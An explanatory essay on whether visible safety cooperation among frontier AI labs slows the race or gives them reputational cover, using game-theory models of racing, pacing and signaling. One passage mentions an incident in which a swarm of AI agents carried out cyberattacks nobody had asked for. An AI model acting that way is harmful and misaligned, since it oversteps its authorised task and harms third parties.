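# Does Visible Safety Cooperation Between AI Labs Slow the Race or Legitimize It?

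## What lab cooperation consists of and what is claimed for it

Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They compete for customers, researchers and investors, but since 2023 they have also cooperated publicly on safety. They have signed joint pledges, tested one another's models and, since September 2026, made plans for a common standards body. Some people inside and outside the industry expect this cooperation to build trust between rivals and so slow the race towards more powerful systems, while others expect it to win the labs public credit and spare them regulation as the race goes on.

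### Why competition can erode safety work

In this debate, racing means developing or releasing AI faster, or with less safety work, than a lab would choose if its rivals were not doing the same. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three were at OpenAI, gives an early account of why a lab might race. In its account, liability law, regulation and customers who avoid unsafe products ordinarily make a company careful, but all three looked weaker for AI. A buyer cannot judge how safe a neural network is by inspecting it. Some of the harm also falls on people who never bought the product, so it does not reduce the seller's sales.

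A careful lab spends money and time on testing and on research into social effects, and it may have to shelve a lucrative product. If the first company to market also gets the scarce researchers and the customers who later find it hard to switch, a lab that tests for an extra month may lose both to a competitor. The labs then face a collective action problem, in which every lab may prefer that all of them test thoroughly, but each still has a reason to test less because it cannot count on the others.

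The argument holds only if the first mover has at least a moderate advantage, and Askell and colleagues concede that late entrants often do better because they can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. They also assume, as a worst case, that companies are motivated only by profit, though they do not believe this is true.

Later evidence that the pressure is real is mostly testimony. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company is "under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, quotes a safety researcher who left OpenAI in 2024 as saying that even if one lab wants to be responsible, others can cut corners to catch up, which "pushes all to speed up". Insiders are well placed to know about this pressure, but none of them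 measured how much safety work it had displaced.

### Five kinds of cooperation, ordered by cost

Rival labs can cooperate on safety at very different prices, and the price matters for what the cooperation can prove.

Joint statements are the least binding form of cooperation. A lab that signs one loses little if it later breaks its word, and game theorists call this kind of message "cheap talk". Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that six AI companies and President Trump signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight in September 2026.

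Sharing information takes staff time, and a lab that describes its incidents or safety methods may embarrass itself or help a competitor. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 partly as a place to share such information.

In mutual testing, each lab lets a rival look for failures in its models and publish them. OpenAI and Anthropic did this in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly released models (OpenAI, 2025).

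Common standards with audits constrain a lab's business more, because a lab that fails a test may have to hold back a product. A third-party audit is a check of a firm's conduct by someone the firm does not control. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors (Stan 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). It would be a self-regulatory organization, a private body that sets and enforces rules for its member firms. The labs modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms.

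Agreed limits on pace are the greatest sacrifice for a lab, because it gives up some of the speed on which it competes. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance, without stopping development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposed that labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He added that some of this would be legally difficult without government support. The difficulty, Felstead explains, is that a court could read a joint pause as an agreement between competitors to restrict output, which courts view with great suspicion under US competition law.

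This ranking by how much a lab gives up is approximate, because a lab may give up less in an audit whose scope it chooses than in one candid incident report. Labs that give up little are also not always reluctant to do more. The 2025 joint test covered only models already on the market, but Felstead suggests that the two labs may have avoided testing unreleased ones because they feared the competition authorities.

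### The two claims and who makes them

According to the first claim, cooperation gives a lab assurance, or reason to believe that its rivals will be careful if it is. The lab then has less reason to fear that a rival will overtake it during an extra month of testing, so it takes the month. Its rivals do the same, and development slows.

Askell and colleagues gave an early version of the argument, listing five conditions that they think make cooperation more likely. One is high trust between developers. The other four concern payoffs: how much the labs gain if all are careful, how much a careful lab loses when others are not, how much a lab gains by cheating, and how much everyone loses if all cheat. A joint test or pledge does not obviously change what a lab would gain by cheating. Felstead is more hopeful. He expects collaboration to reduce hostility and give each lab a stake in the others'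 commitment to safety.

Amodei is the claim's most prominent advocate, but part of his reasoning doesn't depend on labs trusting each other. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, recruits choose the company because of it, and Amodei asks them to give that reason to the employers they turned down. He reports that those employers almost always become more interested in the practice. This requires an audience that rewards safety and can tell which lab deserves the reward. His plan for embedded evaluators fits the trust chain better. Outside staff, from a group such as the evaluator METR, would have roughly the access of an employee and could confirm to rivals that a lab was keeping to a limit.

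The second claim also begins with public credit. It holds that visible cooperation persuades voters and legislators that the labs have the danger under control. Pressure for binding law then falls, legislators who might have acted do not, and the labs keep racing. The credit here is reputational cover, meaning public credit for safety that exceeds what a firm has done. In AI, this is usually called safetywashing.

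Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, comes close to this view. He accepts that Amodei believes what he writes, but argues that the proposals all benefit Anthropic, which he regards as the current leader, and that the company can revise them once they get in its way. He also argues that it is a mistake to let the industry shape its own regulation. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, argues that the White House accord turned self-regulation, in which an industry's firms write and police their own rules, into state policy. Earlier, Romero (2023), in *There's No AI Race*, took the founding of the Frontier Model Forum as evidence that its four members had always been on one team and that the race was a "masquerade".

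Several other critics come close to this claim but don't make it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and other groups in a letter to the Senate on September 16. The signers called the labs' recent transparency commitments "a step forward" and asked for mandatory standards and independent audits because voluntary ones go only as far as the companies allow. A person can hold that view and still think the voluntary steps do some good. The title of Wheeler's *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* likewise asserts that self-regulation is insufficient, a weaker charge than saying it does harm.

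Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* makes a different complaint. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company, accuses the dominant labs of forming a cartel that would write the rules for everyone else. His firm competes with those labs, so he has a commercial interest in who sets the rules. His charge is also hard to reconcile with the last link in the second claim, because cartels usually restrict output. A real cartel of frontier labs might slow the race while harming firms like his.

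Cooperation could also both slow the race and legitimize it. It could slow the race by changing what labs believe about each other, and legitimize it by changing what the public believes about labs. A single joint test could therefore make two companies more careful while also making a senator less worried about them. Amodei concedes a related tension in his own strategy, which is that a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

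Cooperation could also do neither, if the steps are too small to change what anyone does. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that his group, the AI Futures Project, modeled a six-week delay to one pretraining run, the long first stage of building a model, while other research continued. The delay pushed back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, a figure he thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic took that step alone, so the result doesn't directly test cooperation, but an agreement of similar size would barely slow the field.

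### Forestalling and federal preemption

The second claim depends on what happens to law, where two mechanisms are easy to confuse. Forestalling means acting voluntarily so that legislators pass no law or a weaker one. Federal preemption is the rule that US federal law overrides state law. The evidence of successful forestalling is a bill that failed or was weakened, whereas preemption requires Congress to pass a law. Economists often write that firms "preempt" regulation when they mean that firms forestall it, which adds to the confusion.

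A company can offer voluntary standards as a reason for Congress not to regulate, and also support a light federal statute that would displace stricter state laws. The signers of the ARI letter treated these as separate dangers. They asked for standards set by government, and separately asked that states keep the right to go beyond them, so that Congress would not replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones. A lab's support for federal legislation is therefore weak evidence against the second claim until one knows what the bill would do to state law.

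### Five tests

The claims lead to different expectations about things that an outsider can, at least in principle, observe.

| Test | If cooperation slows the race | If cooperation provides cover |
|---|---|---|
| Do labs bear a cost? | They accept steps that an insincere lab would avoid | They favor steps that cost little |
| Can outsiders verify conduct? | Independent auditors see internal work and report freely | Labs decide what outsiders see |
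| Does anyone punish breaches? | A lab that breaks a rule pays for it | A breach has no consequence |
| Does the pace change? | Development is slower than it would have been | Development goes on as before |
| Do laws come later or weaker? | Cooperation leaves legislation as strong as it would have been | Bills stall or soften because the labs have acted |

The cost test is based on the idea of a costly signal, an act that reveals intentions because an insincere actor would lose too much by copying it. A lab that intends to race can sign a statement as easily as one that does not, but letting a competitor examine an unreleased model would be much harder for it.

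Amodei and his critics disagree most directly about verification and punishment. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment on pace, and cites the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors are there only because government requires them and backs the requirement with the threat of heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. He argues that they would depend on the lab's backers if the backers paid them, and that if they earned a fraction of what the engineers beside them earn, they would eventually apply for the engineers' jobs. The objection is strong against evaluators who can only watch and report, but much weaker against a scheme with penalties that a lab cannot waive. The arrangements of September 2026 were initially weak by that standard. Stan reported that nobody had set out the planned authority's enforcement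 powers, and Görgen notes that under the White House accord no public authority receives reports or can impose sanctions.

### Compared with what?

Comparing one year with another cannot settle the tests on pace and law, because both depend on what would have happened without the cooperation. By Amodei's account, AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build its successors. Labs could therefore cooperate more than in 2025 and also move faster, and the first claim would still hold if they would have moved even faster without cooperating. Gould and Bostock (2026) make the right kind of comparison in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They ran the AI Futures Project's forecasting model with and without a rule that labs wait 60 days before using a new AI model for their own research. With the rule, superintelligence,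 meaning AI far beyond human ability, arrived 126 days later, though this estimate is only as good as the forecasting model.

The effect of cooperation on law is even harder to judge. PBS News reported in *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) that technology executives were asking for AI rules in September 2026, while Trump and Congress were in no hurry to write them. According to Stan, the labs had at first wanted a standards body with federal oversight, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. If no federal law follows, the labs' cooperation may have had nothing to do with it. But their requests for rules don't prove that, since a company risks little by asking for a law it does not expect to get.

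A simple before-and-after comparison can even suggest the wrong direction of effect. Amodei presented his plan partly as a response to an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. The signers of the ARI letter cited that summer's wave of incidents as grounds for binding law. The same events increased both cooperation and the demand for legislation, so someone who looked only at the dates might conclude that cooperation between labs makes the public want more regulation.

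## Models of a race: when assurance slows it and when it does not

We cannot observe what labs would have done without cooperating, so researchers have also studied the question with game theory, which works out what each player would choose given what it expects the others to choose. A formal model of a race omits most real-world detail, but researchers can use it to specify exactly what must be true for one lab's confidence in another to change the first lab's behavior.

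### A game with two labs

Suppose two labs are racing to build a powerful AI system, and each chooses to be careful or fast without seeing the other's choice. A fast lab always beats a careful one, and labs that make the same choice each win half the time. A careful winner builds a safe system. A fast winner causes a disaster with probability d. Each lab values its own safe win at 1, its rival's safe win at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0. At e = 0 a lab doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. This game simplifies the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which calls e "enmity".

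| Situation | Payoff to this lab | If e = 0.6 and d = 0.4 | If e = 0.6 and d = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both labs are careful | 1 − e/2 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| This lab is fast, its rival careful | 1 − d | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| This lab is careful, its rival fast | (1 − d)(1 − e) | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Both labs are fast | (1 − d)(1 − e/2) | 0.42 | 0.56 |

Against a fast rival it is always better to be fast, because a careful lab is certain to lose and still runs the risk of disaster. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* sums up a common defense of building advanced AI as "if we don't build it, then they will". In this game, that defense is sound if the rival is certain to race. Cooperation depends on how a lab should respond to a careful rival. The lab gets 1 − e/2 if it is careful too and 1 − d if it speeds up, so speeding up is better whenever d is less than e/2.

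In that case the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each lab does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they were both careful. Assurance is useless here, because a lab would race and win even if it were certain that its rival would be careful.

If d is greater than e/2, the game is a stag hunt, named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts. Neither lab gains by speeding up alone, so mutual care is stable. Mutual racing is stable too, and which of them occurs depends on what the labs believe about each other. If a lab thinks its rival will be careful with probability p, care is the better choice when

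p > (1 − d)e / (d(2 − e)).

With e = 0.6 and d = 0.4, the right-hand side is 0.36/0.56, or about 64 percent. A lab therefore races if it is 50 percent sure that its rival will take care, and takes care itself if it is 70 percent sure. If joint tests and pledges can raise a lab's confidence above that threshold, they slow the race.

The more dangerous the race, the less confident a lab needs to be that its rival will be careful before it chooses to be careful itself. At d = 0.5 it needs to be only 43 percent sure, and at d = 0.9 only 5 percent. Assurance therefore matters most when racing is dangerous enough that a lab would be careful if its rival were too, but not so dangerous that a small chance of the rival being careful is enough.

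It is hard to tell which of the two games the labs are in. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked if he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he answered "I think so." A player in a stag hunt would answer that way. Amodei said that he "would prefer that", which fits either game, because players in a prisoner's dilemma also prefer mutual care to mutual racing. He added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Labs in a stag hunt don't need enforcement if they trust each other, so his remark suggests that he thinks someone would still be tempted to cheat. Neither speaker gave anything up by answering as he did, so both answers are weak evidence.

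The five conditions for cooperation that Askell and colleagues listed all appear in this game. Trust is the probability p, and the other four correspond to the four rows of the table. A change in any of the four payoffs can partly substitute for trust. For example, if a lab would lose almost nothing by being careful alone, it doesn't need to know much about its rival.

Askell and colleagues also warn that AI development may have no finish line. In what they call a perpetual race, companies compete to stay ahead rather than for a single prize, and they are most tempted to speed up when the gap between them is small. The two-lab game cannot represent this because it has only one winner and one moment of choice.

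### How safer technology can speed up a race

Suppose two labs at d = 0.4 trust each other enough to be careful, so the risk of disaster is zero. They then share safety research that halves the danger of moving fast, lowering d to 0.2. The payoff for speeding up alone rises from 0.60 to 0.80, which exceeds the 0.70 each lab gets from mutual care. Both labs now race, the risk of disaster rises from 0 to 20 percent, and each lab's expected payoff falls from 0.70 to 0.56. The research favors cooperation by reducing the loss from being the only careful lab, but it also raises the payoff from cheating and makes a race less frightening.

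The result depends on where the labs start. If they had distrusted each other and already been racing at d = 0.4, the same research would have cut the risk from 40 percent to 20 percent. If the research had gone much further and lowered d to 0.02, the labs would still have raced, but with a 2 percent risk. Sharing safety research does harm when the progress is partial and the labs had been holding back out of fear.

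Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found the same effect in a more detailed model of two rival states. Each state has a level of technical knowledge from 1 to 3 and a fixed chance of moving up a level in each period. It can wait or deploy the most powerful version of the technology it can build. Once it reaches level 2, it can also choose to deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win the race and to cause a disaster. At level 3 the technology is safe. Each state's payoff is −1 if there is a disaster, −e if it loses the race and 0 if it wins.

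In one example, with e = 0.3, a leader at level 2 faces a laggard at level 1. If deploying the most powerful version carries less than about a 17 percent chance of disaster, both states deploy it at every stage. Between 17 and 20 percent, the laggard can hold back, and above about 20 percent, the leader can too. A safety advance that cuts the chance from 21 percent to 16 percent can therefore make a disaster more likely over the whole race. Stafford and colleagues call this "risk compensation", meaning that people act more dangerously once each dangerous act becomes safer. They suggest that researchers should sometimes delay sharing safety results until those results can reduce the danger substantially.

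Hostile rivals are less prone to this problem because they are already deploying their riskiest systems, so better safety can only help. Partial progress on safety may unsettle more restrained rivals, which is awkward for labs that hope to build trust by sharing safety methods. Askell and colleagues recommend shared research as one of four strategies, along with correcting misconceptions about AI development, opening it to more oversight and rewarding firms that keep to safety standards.

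Stafford and colleagues report only the least dangerous equilibrium (a set of choices that no player would want to change alone) in each case. Their results therefore describe rivals who coordinate as well as they can, and real rivals may do worse.

The same model bears on whether a leading lab should help a weaker one. According to the public summary of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, leaves a risky technology alone until it catches up, so helping it makes the race more dangerous. A very hostile laggard whose inferior technology works fairly well gambles on that technology at once. Catching up lowers the risk in this case, because the laggard can then get the same performance more safely. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader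 shares other discoveries in return. In some conditions neither side has a reason to break the pact, so nobody has to enforce it.

### Pacing without an agreement

In the two-lab game, a careful lab loses immediately and permanently, but real labs can slow down, watch their rivals and speed up again. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximizing firms that can do this. At every moment, each firm chooses how fast to advance its capability, at a speed between 0 and 1. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, also between 0 and 1. There is no danger as long as the leading firm's capability stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster can strike at any time and end both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Pacing means advancing at exactly the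 speed of safety research.

The outcome depends on a single measure of how dangerous racing is, which Fudenberg and Koh call the effective hazard. It has two cutoffs:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- Between that value and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and universal racing is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case at 0.9, between the two, where the game is again a stag hunt and assurance decides the outcome. A firm with a small lead considers slowing down until its rival draws level. If the rival will then pace with it, slowing down is more profitable than racing on. If the rival will race forever, slowing down earns the leader 0.340 per unit of its current profit and racing on earns 0.345, so the leader races.

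Below the lower cutoff, both firms earn more from racing together than from pacing together, so unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, they have no common interest in slowing down and nothing to assure each other of. The model counts only the firms' own lost profits as the cost of a disaster. If everyone else would lose far more, the firms could be content with a race that is terrible for the public. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find pacing easier if they took some of those losses into account.

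Above the upper cutoff, a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does, because the safety it gains in that time is worth more than the part of its lead it gives up. The leader therefore doesn't need any assurance to slow down. This case doesn't arise in the two-lab game, because the careful lab in that game cannot resume the race.

This model also complicates the warning about shared safety research, because faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers one cutoff from 0.5 to 0.1 and the other from 1 to 0.2. A firm that keeps step with safety then gives up little, since it moves almost as fast as a firm that races. Research that only makes racing less dangerous has the opposite effect, as when d fell in the two-lab game.

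The two-lab game gives the same answer if being careful is less of a handicap. With d = 0.2, if a fast lab beats a careful one less than three-quarters of the time, instead of always, speeding up alone is worth less than 0.70 and mutual care is stable again. On this reasoning, labs that share quicker ways to test a model help slow the race, while labs that share ways to make a rushed release less likely to go wrong may speed it up. Many safety methods probably do some of both.

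In these models, the racers do not choose how fast safety improves. Fudenberg and Koh fix g, and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another model of a race between two identical players, also fixes the rate at which they learn to be safe. So neither model can predict how much safety research labs would choose to do, alone or together.

Hidden work makes pacing harder. If a firm can see its rival's models only after a delay L, a rival that breaks the pace builds up a lead of L(1 − g) before the firm can respond, and the firm may never close it. In the middle range, roughly, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh note that an embedded evaluator such as METR could shorten the delay by tracking models that a firm has not yet released. This supports Amodei's case for such evaluators, but only where racing is dangerous enough, because below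 the lower cutoff no delay is short enough to sustain pacing.

### What labs should know about each other

An older result seems to contradict this. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams can be more dangerous when they know more about each other's capabilities. In their model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus s, wins. Its system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. When μ is large, capability matters much more than cutting safety, because going from full safety to none adds only 1 to a team's score.

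Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Each extra win is worth se, because the rival it displaces would have succeeded with probability s. The team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ/(en),

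or at full safety if that figure exceeds 1. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en).

A team that knows only its own capability x chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so strong teams are safer than weak ones. If everyone's capabilities are public, the leader's safety level depends on its margin Δ over the second-best team. The leader can choose a level as high as Δ/e, up to 1, before the runner-up finds it worthwhile to reduce its own safety and challenge it.

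With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, these formulas give a zero chance of disaster when teams don't know any capabilities, including their own, 33 percent when each team knows only its own, and 42 percent when both are public. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks only if it is weak, so the winner is reckless only if every team is weak. When capabilities are public, two strong teams also take risks if they are closely matched, and a close race is more likely than one in which every team is weak. Private information can also be more dangerous than public information. At e = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, where the teams are less hostile and capability matters little, the chance of disaster is 78 percent with private information and 67 percent with public.

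The result depends on the best score always winning. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes this assumption by letting luck affect who wins. A state that leads by k in net performance wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−mk)), where m measures how decisive the race is. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 62 percent of the time if m = 5 and 88 percent if m = 20. As m grows without limit, the public-information case gives the same strategies as the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

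More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners slightly then raises the chance of winning by more. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is the riskier kind only in decisive races. In one of their examples, with enmity at 0.9, this happens once decisiveness (m) passes about 6. Below that, public information helps because a state that learns it is far behind stops taking risks, and two states that learn they are close gain less from cutting corners.

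Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet Union exaggerated its arsenal, and the US Air Force privately believed that the United States was far behind. The United States rushed to build missiles and had 40 by 1961, when it learned that the Soviet Union had four. This example fits the model but does little to test it, because they chose it as an illustration.

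In their basic model, too, only the winner's safety affects the risk of disaster. When they let the loser's carelessness also contribute, the risk rises, because each state bears the full burden of its own care but shares the benefit. That version is probably closer to an industry in which several labs release powerful systems within months of each other.

These results are consistent with the case for evaluators, because the two involve different kinds of information. In these one-shot models, teams make no promises and cannot respond to each other, so a team uses information about a rival's strength mainly to judge how hard it must race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, each firm can answer a rival's sprint with its own, and information makes that threat effective. A joint exercise does less to support that threat if it reveals how capable each lab's models are but not whether the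 lab is keeping to a limit.

Even news about restraint can do harm. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops development can never restart, and its rival finds out only after a random delay. Each firm also fears that the other may be irrational and will never stop. If trust is low, both race until disaster strikes. If trust is moderate, rational firms may stop together or race forever. If trust is high, two rational firms are unlikely to both race forever.

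Faster news of a rival's stop makes it safer to stop first, because a rational rival will soon follow, but it also makes it more tempting to keep going until the rival's stop is confirmed. In one example, each firm thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational. If news takes more than about 2.3 units of time on average, the firms can still agree to stop at once. If the average delay is between about 0.56 and 2.3, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. Below about 0.56, stopping first becomes worthwhile. Better monitoring can therefore make matters worse before it makes them better. The firms need so little trust because the example assumes an extremely dangerous technology, so the 8 percent shouldn't be read as an estimate for AI labs, and neither should the 64 percent in the two-lab game.

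### More labs, outsiders and penalties

Most of these results are for two players, and adding players generally makes care harder to sustain. If n labs are all careful in the simple game, each wins 1/n of the time and gets 1 − e(n − 1)/n. With e = 0.6 and d = 0.4, a third lab lowers this to 0.60, the same as a lab would get by speeding up alone. A fourth lowers it to 0.55, so a lab does better by racing even if it is certain that every rival will be careful. The game has changed from a stag hunt to a prisoner's dilemma, although the technology is no less dangerous. A larger group also makes it harder to be confident that everyone will be careful. If a lab is 90 percent sure of each of three rivals, independently, it is only 73 percent sure that all three will be careful.

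Armstrong and colleagues find the same tendency. With e = 1, μ = 2 and no information, the chance of disaster is zero with two teams and 60 percent with five. The exception is when information is private and skill matters a great deal, because a larger field is then less likely to have a weak, reckless winner. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. With more firms, the industry devotes a larger share of its resources to speed. Beyond a critical number, firms keep racing even though reaching artificial general intelligence, or AGI, has a negative expected value for them. Mergers are among the measures that can help in some versions of this model. This result is in tension with the complaint that cooperating labs are forming a cartel, since mergers also reduce competition.

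Assurance between members does not change what an outsider that never joins will do. Suppose that two labs in the simple game are willing to be careful, with e = 0.6 and d = 0.4, and that a third company will be fast whatever they do. If the third company is as capable as they are, it beats them both when they are careful, so each would do better to race. If it is far behind, they can ignore it. If a member that sped up would be sure to beat the outsider, mutual care remains stable as long as the outsider would win less than about 22 percent of the time against two careful labs. A club of leading labs can therefore slow down without the rest of the industry, but only by as much as its lead allows.

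In a game that Domingos and Han devised, and which *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) restates, two companies choose in every round between a safe step and an unsafe one that takes them 50% further. The race ends after a hidden number of rounds. The leader wins a prize but may then suffer a setback, which becomes more likely with each unsafe step it has taken. In any single round, the unsafe step has the higher payoff whatever the other company does, so only the risk of a later setback discourages companies from taking it. The winner's setback doesn't harm the loser, so the companies have no shared disaster to avoid. Stafford and colleagues found that their own main results still hold when the harm falls only on the state that deployed the technology, which suggests that a race can make competitors less careful even without a shared catastrophe.

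The simple game shows how large a penalty must be to deter racing. At d = 0.2, where assurance is useless, a lab gets 0.80 from racing against a careful rival and 0.70 if both take care. A fine of more than 0.10 on any lab that races makes mutual care stable, though each lab must still trust the other to take care. A fine of more than 0.24 makes care the better choice even against a rival that races, so trust is no longer needed. If only half of all breaches are detected, both fines must be twice as large.

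The labs could in principle impose such a fine on themselves by signing a pledge with a penalty for breaking it. Both would gain if both signed, since mutual care is worth 0.70 to each lab and the race only 0.56. A lab that signed alone would either pay the fine or lose the race, so the pledge would have to take effect only after both had signed.

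## Signals: when a joint exercise reveals a lab's intentions

In the two-lab game at d = 0.4, a lab takes care only if it is more than about 64 percent sure that its rival will too. It cannot observe its rival's intentions directly, and a rival that plans to race has good reason to hide that. A joint exercise can raise the lab's confidence only if a rival that plans to race would be less likely to take part, or less likely to do well, than one that plans to take care. Economists developed this theory in the 1970s by studying job applicants, and political scientists later applied it to states.

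### Why the cost has to differ

Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) considers an employer who cannot tell how productive an applicant will be. Some applicants will produce 1 and others 2, and the employer pays each what it expects them to produce. In the example, education does not raise productivity, but the more productive applicants find it easier, so y units of education cost them y/2 and cost the others y.

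Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches a cutoff y* and 1 to anyone else. Reaching the cutoff raises an applicant's pay by 1. A less productive applicant would have to spend y* to reach it, so they won't if y* is above 1. A more productive applicant spends only half as much, so they will if y* is below 2. Any cutoff between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the applicants perfectly, which economists call a separating equilibrium.

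In a pooling equilibrium, everyone sends the same signal, so the employer learns nothing from it. If half the applicants are productive and the cutoff is below 0.5, they all get the education. The employer then pays each of them the average, 1.5, and would pay only 1 to anyone without it. Spence concluded that there can be "stable prerequisites for jobs that convey no information". This can happen even when education costs everyone the same.

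A joint safety test may not reveal whether a lab is sincere, meaning it will be careful as long as its rivals are, or opportunistic, meaning it wants credit for care but will race anyway. Suppose that, for either kind of lab, a reputation for sincerity is worth 10 points and taking part in a published mutual test subtracts 1. Both kinds take part because refusing would make them look opportunistic, so observers learn nothing about either lab's intentions. If half of all labs are sincere and observers give each lab half of the full credit, each gains 5 points and loses 1. If nobody had come to expect the test, each would have kept all 5. The test may still find faults in the models, which is a good reason to run it.

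Now suppose that a lab can offer independent evaluators open-ended access to its work. Doing so reduces a sincere lab's payoff by 4, mostly through staff time and lost secrecy. It reduces an opportunist's payoff by 15, because either the evaluators would catch it cutting corners or it would have to stop. The sincere lab offers access and ends up 6 better off. The opportunist would end up 5 worse off, so it declines, and observers can tell the two apart.

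Giving access can distinguish the two kinds of lab only if they lose different amounts by it. If both lost 4, both would accept, and if both lost 12, neither would. Spence also found that a suitable signal may not exist. If his applicants could get education only in blocks of one unit or three, one unit would be too little to distinguish anyone and three would be too much even for the productive applicants. Labs may have the same difficulty if their only options are a brief test of released models and opening all their trade secrets to outsiders.

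### How far a passed test should change a rival's mind

Most tests sort labs imperfectly, and Bayes' rule gives the belief that an observer should hold after seeing the result. Suppose a rival starts out 50 percent sure that a lab is sincere, and knows that 95 percent of sincere labs and 80 percent of opportunists would pass a certain test. After a pass, the probability that the lab is sincere is

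(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) ≈ 0.54.

The rival is now 54 percent sure, well short of the 64 percent threshold. If only 20 percent of opportunists would pass, the rival would be 83 percent sure and would slow down. To move a rival from 50 percent to the threshold, nearly half of all opportunists must fail the test.

A more suspicious rival needs a better test. If it starts out only 20 percent sure, a pass on the stricter test raises its confidence to 54 percent, which isn't enough to stop it from racing. Repetition could help in principle, since four passes on the weaker test would raise a rival's confidence from 50 percent to about 67 percent if the results were independent. They probably wouldn't be, because an opportunist that can pass the test once can usually pass it again.

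On an easy test, a failure is much more informative than a pass. Five percent of sincere labs fail the weaker test, compared with 20 percent of opportunists, so a failure lowers the rival's confidence that a lab is sincere from 50 percent to 20 percent. If labs may keep failures private and outsiders don't know that a test took place, observers never see the most informative result.

### Cheap talk, sunk costs and tied hands

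Cheap talk normally doesn't change a rival's belief, so a rival that was 50 percent sure beforehand should still be 50 percent sure afterwards. But Trager shows in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* that cheap talk can carry information when the listener's reaction makes it risky. A lab that tells its investors it will delay a product may lose funding if they believe it, so a lab with no such plan has little reason to claim one.

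Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways for a leader to go beyond cheap talk. A leader can sink costs by spending money up front that can't be recovered, or tie hands by creating a penalty that applies only if the leader breaks a commitment. In his model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands. A lab sinks costs when it builds a testing facility, and ties its hands when it signs a pledge with a fine for breaking it.

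Real signals often combine a certain loss with a conditional effect. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev, 2005) points out that mobilizing an army costs money regardless and also makes victory more likely if war comes. Bluffing becomes possible in a model that includes both effects. Open-ended access for evaluators also combines the two. It takes staff time whatever the lab does, but exposure hurts the lab only if it has been cutting corners, and this difference separates labs that cut corners from labs that don't.

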